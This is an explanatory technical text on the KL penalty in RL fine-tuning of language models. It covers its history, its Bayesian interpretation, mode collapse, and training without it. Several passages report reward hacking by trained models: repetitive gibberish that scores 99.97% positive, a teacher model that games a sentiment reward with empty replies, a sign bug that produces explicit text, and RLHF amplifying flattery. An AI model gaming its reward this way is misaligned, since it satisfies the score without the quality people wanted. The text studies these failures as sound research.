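Earlier systems such as MIXER used next-word training only as a starting point, so RL could overwrite what the network had learned. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to keep that knowledge because they doubted that their reward captured everything that mattered. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used RL to teach it rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The RL objective was the reward minus the KL divergence of the network's note probabilities from those of a frozen copy of the original network.

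Without the frozen copy, the policy learned the rules, but its melodies no longer resembled the songs. The original network gave its notes a typical probability of about 0.026, the same as for random choices among the 38 possible actions. The versions that used the copy stayed closer to real melodies. They also cut the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

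Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same idea to chatbots. They point out that the penalty has two parts, which are easier to see if the logarithm is written as a difference:

$$-\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} = \log \rho(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The term $\log \rho$ rewards realistic text, as measured by its probability under the reference model. The term $-\log \pi$ rewards variety, because its average is the policy's entropy.

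The reward combined signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. A chatbot trained without the KL penalty asked a question in every turn and filled all 30 available tokens with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" One trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. On seven-point scales, adding the penalty to the same algorithm raised users' average ratings from 2.36 to 3.24 for fluency and from 1.87 to 2.38 for overall quality.

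These ratings are still low. The chatbots with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the original model, but Jaques and colleagues found no improvement over it in rated quality, so the penalty mostly kept RL from making the model worse. They trained the chatbots on a fixed collection of earlier conversations, and the policy couldn't try out new replies. In that setting the penalty also keeps the policy near replies that appear in the data, so the results don't show how much it would help in ordinary on-policy training.

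### Ziegler's experiments with GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the penalty with a much larger pretrained model and a reward learned from people. They started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it further on books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, the model had to write the next 24 tokens in a style that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. For each style, people chose the best of four continuations 5,000 times. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, then ran PPO on two million continuations.

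Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

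If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 9, the error $e_t$ is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. At 15, the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles after 35 adjustments. Clipping prevents one unusual batch from changing $\beta$ very much. Researchers still use controllers of this kind, for example in *ClaHF* (2026), which trains text classifiers.

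The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 nats per token, so each token is typically about 1.5 times ($e^{0.42}$) as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the whole continuation is typically about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as likely. This lets the policy change its style considerably while using words that are still plausible under the reference model. In one sample, GPT-2 continued a scene at a police station with a routine request to speak to an officer. After training for positive text, the model wrote that the constable smiled at the visitors and was "obviously pleased to see them". People preferred the trained models' continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style.

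Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, which helps to keep the policy's output varied.
- It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the basic version of the method, the reward model learns only from texts by the reference model, so its scores for very different texts may mean little.
- In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. The labellers were asked about style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

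A more recent survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), also lists variety and protection against reward hacking (earning a high score without the quality the score should measure) as reasons for the penalty. Its other reason is that the penalty makes the optimisation problem mathematically well-posed.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, replacing the human judgments with a classifier that predicts whether a product review is positive. The policy responded to three unrelated story openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. This is both language drift, since the text is meaningless, and distribution collapse, since it is the same for every prompt.

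They also tried keeping only the entropy bonus. The output became a little more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the average score was just as high. Variety alone evidently didn't keep the text fluent. Fluency also required the $\log \rho$ term, which contains the information about how people write.

With a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters, Ziegler and colleagues plotted the classifier's reward against the KL divergence. Policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. The best possible reward rises with divergence, but more and more slowly, and the optimal policy for a given $\beta$ lies where the slope of that curve equals $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, moving one nat further is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 to the average reward. The optimal policy also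 has a simple formula, which is the basis of the Bayesian interpretation. After two million continuations, the trained policies were still well below the best possible curve, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The curve measures only the classifier's reward, which can keep rising while the text gets worse. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments in which real performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large.

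### What the penalty cannot prevent

A policy can exploit a flawed reward while still writing fluent English. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.03 for the posts and 0.1 for the articles. The resulting models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

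The penalty did little to prevent copying because a copied sentence is fluent, on topic and not especially improbable under the original model. Even before RL, the model began about 10% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article. The human comparisons then rewarded copying, with labellers preferring the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did improve accuracy in their small check, where 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with six of 30 for the original model on each task. A model that had first learned from human-written summaries copied whole sentences much less often after RL, 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news.

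A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed even more clearly that a model can stay fluent while behaving badly. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the policy close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it in response to any opening. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the KL penalty narrows the search to policies near the reference model, but training still maximises the same imperfect reward within that region.

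A policy can also behave very differently from the reference model while its divergence stays small. A policy that always does something the reference model does once in 22,000 attempts has a divergence of only $\ln 22{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed the same total for a continuation of 24 tokens. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues tested how a policy would behave under such a limit. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

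With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student did the same, so many exchanges fit within the 256-token limit, each earning half a point. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. Once a transcript contains several, the reference model also assigns high probability to more of them, so continuing adds very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 still judged the original model's conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers and 89% with the 20-nat teachers.

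Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed $\beta$, but couldn't find a value that worked. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They built a hard limit into the network instead, so the silence appeared under a stricter constraint than usual. The evidence comes from only a few runs with one unusual reward, but it shows why a low average divergence per token can be misleading. In a long conversation, a policy can incur the penalty once for a change that affects everything afterwards.

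In theory, even a tiny total divergence can be dangerous if the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the reference model writes a certain text once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and are no more useful than the reference model. The two reward models they tested didn't seem to have this problem, and capping the reward would avoid it.

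The penalty can also preserve mistakes, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model even where the reference model is wrong. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) pretrained a small GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out the steps, then used RL to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens at which the pretrained model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its initial value. The policy learned the task much better when the penalty was reduced wherever the pretrained model was uncertain. The experiments covered only one small model and one simple task.

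The problem is worst when the reference model gives the right token a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a policy that always chooses the token has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model at that step. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 1.38 points from the reward, more than the one point that a correct answer typically earns. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that training with the standard penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. But training without the penalty produced larger gains on the MATH benchmark.

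Periodically resetting the reference model may be a better compromise than lowering $\beta$ over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering $\beta$ gradually worked better than keeping it fixed, but that resets, which Huang and colleagues also recommend, worked better still. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near texts that the reward model has been scoring accurately, whereas a weaker penalty on the distance from the original model does not.

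## In what sense is fine-tuning with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference revises probabilities when new evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility beforehand. It multiplies each of these by a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty provably has the form of a posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior. It is less clear that a reward is a kind of evidence, or that real training runs get close to the posterior.

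### From penalised reward to posterior

To keep the formulas short, leave out the prompt and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to a text $y$. The policy $\pi$ then has the objective

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write the reward as a logarithm, $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and merge the two sums:

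$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

2. The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum $Z$ to get a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

3. Replace the denominator in step 1 with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

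The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and raising $J$ brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ as measured by this divergence. The penalty is a different divergence, which measures the policy's distance from the reference model.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gets the same result by setting the derivative with respect to each text's probability to zero while keeping the total probability at 1. At the optimum, every text has the same penalised reward, $\beta \log Z$. If one text had a higher penalised reward than another, shifting probability towards it would increase the objective.

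| Bayesian inference | Fine-tuning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Prior | The reference model, $\pi_0$ |
| Likelihood | $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ |
| Total probability of the evidence | $Z$ |
| Posterior | The optimal policy, $\pi^*$ |
| Variational approximation | The trained policy, $\pi$ |

Korbak and colleagues make this a real use of Bayes' rule by setting $\beta$ to 1 and treating $\exp(r(y))$ as the probability that a text meets some standard. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. A text with an 80% chance of being inoffensive gets a reward of $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$, and exponentiating this gives 0.8 again. The posterior is then the distribution of the original model's texts given that they are inoffensive, and $Z$ is the probability that a random text from the original model is inoffensive. Rewards can't be above zero, because a probability can't exceed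 1. Any reward with a known maximum can meet this condition, since subtracting the maximum from every reward leaves the posterior unchanged.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference, a standard way around this problem, searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here the family contains every distribution the network can represent, and RL does the search. The search doesn't need $Z$, since $Z$ is the same for every policy.

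### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a request with a plain reply, a friendly one or a delightful one. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the prior times the exponentiated reward is

- $0.70 \times e^0 = 0.70$ for the plain reply,
- $0.29 \times e^1 = 0.79$ for the friendly reply,
- $0.01 \times e^3 = 0.20$ for the delightful reply.

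These add up to $Z = 1.69$, and dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The delightful reply is 12 times as common as before, but the plain one still appears often.

We can now add a string of gibberish that the reference model writes with probability $10^{-30}$ and a faulty reward model gives its highest score, 5. The table shows the posterior for different values of $\beta$.

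| $\beta$ | Plain | Friendly | Delightful | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | $9 \times 10^{-29}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | $3 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | $5 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 0.035 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The gibberish stays negligible over most of this range and then takes over abruptly. It draws level with the delightful reply when $10^{-30} e^{5/\beta} = 0.01\, e^{3/\beta}$, which gives $\beta = 2/\ln(10^{28})$, or about 0.031. In general, a text $a$ with a higher reward but a lower prior probability than text $b$ overtakes it when

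$$\beta < \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\ln\left(\pi_0(b)/\pi_0(a)\right)}$$

The prior therefore protects against a reward error only up to a point, which depends on how large the error is and how improbable the text is. If there were a million such strings of gibberish, their combined prior would be $10^{-24}$, and they would become more probable than the delightful reply once $\beta$ fell below about 0.039.

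The posterior also predicts how common any feature of the text will become. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the average of a feature $g$ changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is over texts from the original model. Suppose 20% of the original answers flatter the user, and $e^{r/\beta}$ averages 3 for those answers and 2 for the others. The share of flattering answers then rises to $0.6/2.2$, or 27%. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose for this to happen, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for whatever reason.

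### Is reinforcement learning the wrong description?

Korbak and colleagues use this mathematics to argue that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone makes the model's distribution collapse even when the reward is perfect. They conclude that the KL penalty changes the goal itself, from finding the best text to approximating a distribution.

Their main support is what they call a double dissociation. RL without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, as earlier experiments had shown, but minimising a divergence without RL works well. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which also trains a model towards a target distribution but minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. The average is then over the target's texts instead of the policy's, so the method is not equivalent to maximising an expected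 reward, but it gets results comparable to those of RL with a penalty. Korbak and colleagues infer that RL with a KL penalty succeeds because it minimises the divergence, not because it maximises the reward.

The argument convincingly shows that a model can improve and stay varied without maximising reward. But minimising a divergence doesn't guarantee good text either, because the target has to be good. With $\beta = 0.03$ in the worked example, a policy that matched its target perfectly would write gibberish 90% of the time.

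Korbak and colleagues' framework accounts for this because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but should otherwise behave normally. The natural target is the original model's distribution without the texts that contain curses. If 5% of the model's texts contain a curse, each of the others becomes about 1.05 times as likely, and their relative probabilities stay the same. A bad result can come from a bad target or from a bad approximation to a good one. A better training algorithm fixes a bad approximation but makes the results of a bad target worse.

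They describe their proposal as preliminary and admit that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. They take the reward model as given, although human labellers in two major projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. They also could not explain why, during RL from human feedback, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

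The posterior may partly explain this regularity after all. If the rewards of the original model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior's average reward is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and its divergence from the prior is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain in reward is therefore

$$\sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

which has the right shape. However, this compares the posteriors for different values of $\beta$, whereas the observed pattern comes from successive points in training, and a policy that is still learning need not match the posterior for any $\beta$.

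### Is a reward really evidence?

The formula for $\pi^*$ holds for any bounded reward, even a meaningless one. If a program rewarded texts for containing the letter q, the optimal policy would still have the form of a posterior. Fan therefore calls the result a "generalized" Bayes update and $\exp(r/\beta)$ a pseudo-likelihood. The update is Bayesian in the ordinary sense only if $\exp(r/\beta)$ is proportional to the probability of some evidence given the text.

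Some rewards come close to defining a clear likelihood. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward of 1 if a cat appears in a camera image and 0 if not. Maximising this reward amounts to conditioning on the presence of a cat. But if the reward is based on how beautiful people find the image, many conditions could lead to equally high ratings, such as a world that is more beautiful than usual or a scene made by somebody who wants the rater's approval. The paper recommends asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which gives the likelihood a clear meaning.

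Even for the cat, the update is exact only in the limit of small $\beta$. A right-or-wrong reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the original model is right 1% of the time, the posterior is right 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026) that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the posterior approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged.

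Reward models trained on human comparisons are harder to interpret. They are usually trained so that the difference between two texts' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. A difference of one point means odds of $e$ to 1, or a 73% chance, that people prefer the higher-scoring text. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior multiplies the odds between the texts by $e$, so the update is as strong as the preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a mild preference has nearly the effect of certainty. Ten independent comparisons that each gave the same odds would justify an update this large, but the labellers haven't made them.

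In a Bayesian analysis, a model of how the evidence arose would fix this strength. Developers instead choose $\beta$ for practical reasons, or let it vary, as Ziegler and colleagues did with the controller that kept the divergence near a target. Each adjustment changed the posterior that their policy was being trained to approximate. Hubinger and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the strength of the update, with $\beta = 0$ corresponding to absolutely certain evidence. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how certain one should be of the evidence.

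### When the posterior itself collapses

Korbak and colleagues write that their account explains why a KL penalty can preserve fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same posterior and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They look at the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, in which $Z$ cancels:

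$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns two texts the same probability, only their rewards determine which one fine-tuning favors. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the text with the higher reward $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, or more than $10^{43}$ times.

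The birthday greetings from the discussion of distribution collapse show how much the variety of outputs depends on $\beta$. Suppose one greeting scores 0.91, a thousand others score 0.90, and the reference model writes them all equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the posterior gives the best greeting a probability of only 0.11%, so people would receive a wide variety. With $\beta = 0.001$, it gives that greeting 96%, so almost everybody would get the same message, even though the penalty is still there and training has worked perfectly.

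The two papers' theorems do not contradict each other. Any positive $\beta$ rules out the strict collapse that Korbak and colleagues derive for plain RL, because every text that the reference model could write keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL-penalised model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is true only formally, since a text with probability $10^{-43}$ will almost never be sampled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description. Maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes it, so the result depends on careful tuning.

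GX-Chen and colleagues point out another problem, which arises when all correct answers earn the same reward, as in most maths training. The reward term is then zero, and correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model. If one valid proof is a thousand times as likely as another under that model, it is also a thousand times as likely under the posterior. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help, because the ratio doesn't depend on $\beta$.

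They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of $\beta$ values, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. This supports their claim that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety, but the posterior can't fully explain the result. The posterior would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that wrote only 2s did not reach it.

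Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It picks the good text $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good text $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The bonus for being rare exactly offsets the low prior, so all good texts have the same probability in the new posterior. If $y$ is a hundred times rarer than $z$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is 0.46. Many runs with MARA learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, a model trained with one version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. It also scored higher on a reward model that it had not trained on.

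Taken literally, though, MARA's target would put nearly all of its probability on nonsense. A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts pages of nonsense that happen to end in the right number. The target gives every accepted text the same probability, and vastly more of these texts are nonsense than readable. Training starts from a fluent model and almost never samples the nonsense, so it doesn't reach the target, which is presumably part of why MARA works.

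### Does training reach the posterior?

Kruszewski and colleagues disagree with GX-Chen's team about why variety is lost. They consider the posterior a good target when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, because it preserves every correct answer the original model could give. They attribute the loss to the way RL approximates the posterior.

Suppose the posterior $\pi^*$ divides its probability equally between two proofs, and a policy $\pi$ writes only one of them. RL minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own texts, so leaving out the other proof raises it to only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The identity at the end of the derivation shows that the policy's penalised reward is below the maximum by $\beta$ times that amount. With $\beta = 0.001$, omitting half of the correct answers lowers the penalised reward by 0.0007 points, which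 sampling noise can easily hide. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, would be infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to a proof that has probability one half under $\pi^*$.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that this difference disappears if the network is flexible enough to match the target exactly. That is correct for perfect optimisation, but Kruszewski and colleagues have evidence that the difference matters in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a system that automatically checks mathematical proofs. They varied the divergence but kept the same target, which was the original model with wrong proofs removed. Divergences close to the one in RL gave the highest success rate per attempt. Those closer to its reverse gave the best coverage, meaning that the model solved more problems at least once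 in 256 attempts. On coverage, they also beat all the earlier methods tested. Since the target was the same throughout, these differences came from how the model approximated it.

Training may also stop long before the policy gets near its target. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies a simplified policy with a separate probability for each text, and gives conditions under which output quality rises quickly. For example, the reward model has to score good texts above the policy's current average, and the penalty must not be too strong. The speed also depends on the starting policy. Two reward models could therefore have equally good posteriors and still lead to very different results after the same number of steps.

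Resets of the reference model give another reason to doubt that training converges. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes alignment as a series of updates in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. Applied to repeated rounds of RL with the same reward, this has an odd consequence. If each of $k$ rounds reached its posterior and then made it the new reference model, the result would be

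$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left(\frac{k\, r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the posterior for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the worked example, $\beta = 0.1$ keeps gibberish away, but four such rounds are equivalent to $\beta = 0.025$, at which it dominates. Yet researchers have found that resets reduce reward hacking more than gradually lowering $\beta$ does. The advantage probably comes from the path that training takes and where it stops, neither of which the posterior describes.

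Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared an explicit KL penalty with stopping training early. At the same divergence from the starting policy, the penalty gave higher reward model scores but no improvement in true quality. Early stopping is not the same as variational inference, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think the theorem covers it. In practice, it may not matter much which method keeps the policy near its starting point.

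In his thesis, Korbak writes that RL from human feedback implements conditioning "in the limit". He distinguishes this from what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which is that a policy trained in practice still works like the original predictive model with a condition added. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The theorem can't settle whether it is true, because it concerns the probabilities of texts and not the internal process that produces them. The theorem also covers only the prompts used in training, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises.

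### Sampling from the posterior without training

If the posterior is the target, we should be able to approach it without RL. The simplest method is to filter the original model's texts. We draw a text, keep it with probability $\exp((r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise try again. The accepted texts are exact samples from the posterior. In the worked example without the gibberish, this takes an average of 12 attempts per accepted text with $\beta = 1$, and 59 with $\beta = 0.5$. For long texts with rare successes, the number of attempts soon becomes prohibitive.

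A cheaper method is to drop unpromising attempts before they are finished. If the reward comes at the end, the posterior's probabilities for the next token are

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the original model might continue the text. Computing it exactly is impractical, but a second network can learn to estimate it.

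Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply this idea to agents that act over many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. Their method needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models that developers can only use over the internet:

1. Collect attempts by the original model at a set of training tasks, and train a smaller network to predict the remaining reward from any point in an attempt.
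2. For a new task, start 15 attempts in parallel.
3. At selected steps, give each attempt a weight based on its reward so far and the predicted remainder. Then draw 15 attempts at random in proportion to these weights, so that poor ones tend to disappear and good ones get copied.
4. When all the attempts have finished, keep the one with the highest reward.

With a perfect value network and an unlimited number of attempts, the weighted attempts would be samples from the posterior. The actual method differs in two ways. First, the network learns to predict the average remaining reward, whereas the posterior depends on the average of the exponentiated reward and so gives more weight to gambles with the same average reward. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the posterior gives an even chance of 0 or 1 about 74 times as much weight as a guaranteed 0.5. Hwang and colleagues found that predicting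 the average worked well compared with using the exact target. Second, the method keeps only the best attempt, whereas a true sample from the posterior would sometimes be mediocre.

The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models, without their built-in reasoning, on the shopping site WebShop, the science experiments of SciWorld and the crafting game TextCraft. Best-of-15 also makes 15 attempts and keeps the best, but runs them all to the end.

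| Task | Model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts instead of one. The guided selection usually adds a smaller amount, but it made GPT-5.1 worse at TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 was already so good at this game that its attempts were too similar for the value network to learn from, and that the method then discarded some promising attempts.

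Hwang and colleagues also compared Agentic Monte Carlo with RL on SciWorld, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for both. With 25 attempts per task, Agentic Monte Carlo beat published results for GRPO. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, five attempts were enough to beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, although much of that advantage may come from the stronger prior. Sampling has to repeat its attempts for every new task, while RL does most of its computation once, during training. The comparison supports Korbak and colleagues' claim that one can choose the target distribution separately from the method of approaching it. It doesn't show that the two methods arrive at the same distribution, because it covered only their scores, not the probabilities they give to different attempts.

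## What keeps text fluent when the KL penalty is weak or absent?

Many developers have removed the KL penalty since 2025, and their models still write mostly readable text. This suggests that the penalty isn't the only thing preventing the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from GPT-2. One reason the text stays readable is that these developers use rewards that gibberish rarely earns. Starting from a pretrained model and training on its own samples also help, but some kinds of collapse still happen.

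### Training without the penalty

DAPO, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a well-documented example of training without a KL penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. They left out the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. That is a reason to expect the penalty to hinder learning, but it doesn't show that removing it is safe.

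The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from near zero to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with RL on the same base model, using twice as many training steps. Yu and colleagues' own first attempt, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%, and they then added one change at a time:

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Let rare tokens rise faster | 38% |
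| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Removing the KL penalty is not one of these steps, so the results don't show whether it helped.

Yu and colleagues found gibberish and repetition in very long responses. They attribute this partly to GRPO's averaging, which gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Training therefore did little to correct these problems in long responses until they gave each token equal weight. They measured accuracy, length and entropy but not readability, so it is hard to tell how fluent the final model was.

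### Who still uses a KL penalty?

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with a very weak penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. In the simple form of the penalty, one point of reward would then offset a divergence of 1,000 nats, but GRPO rescales rewards, so the actual trade-off is different. Guo, Yang and colleagues also point out that the older method of deducting the penalty from the reward token by token discourages long reasoning. If two responses have the same divergence per token, the one that is twice as long loses twice as much reward.

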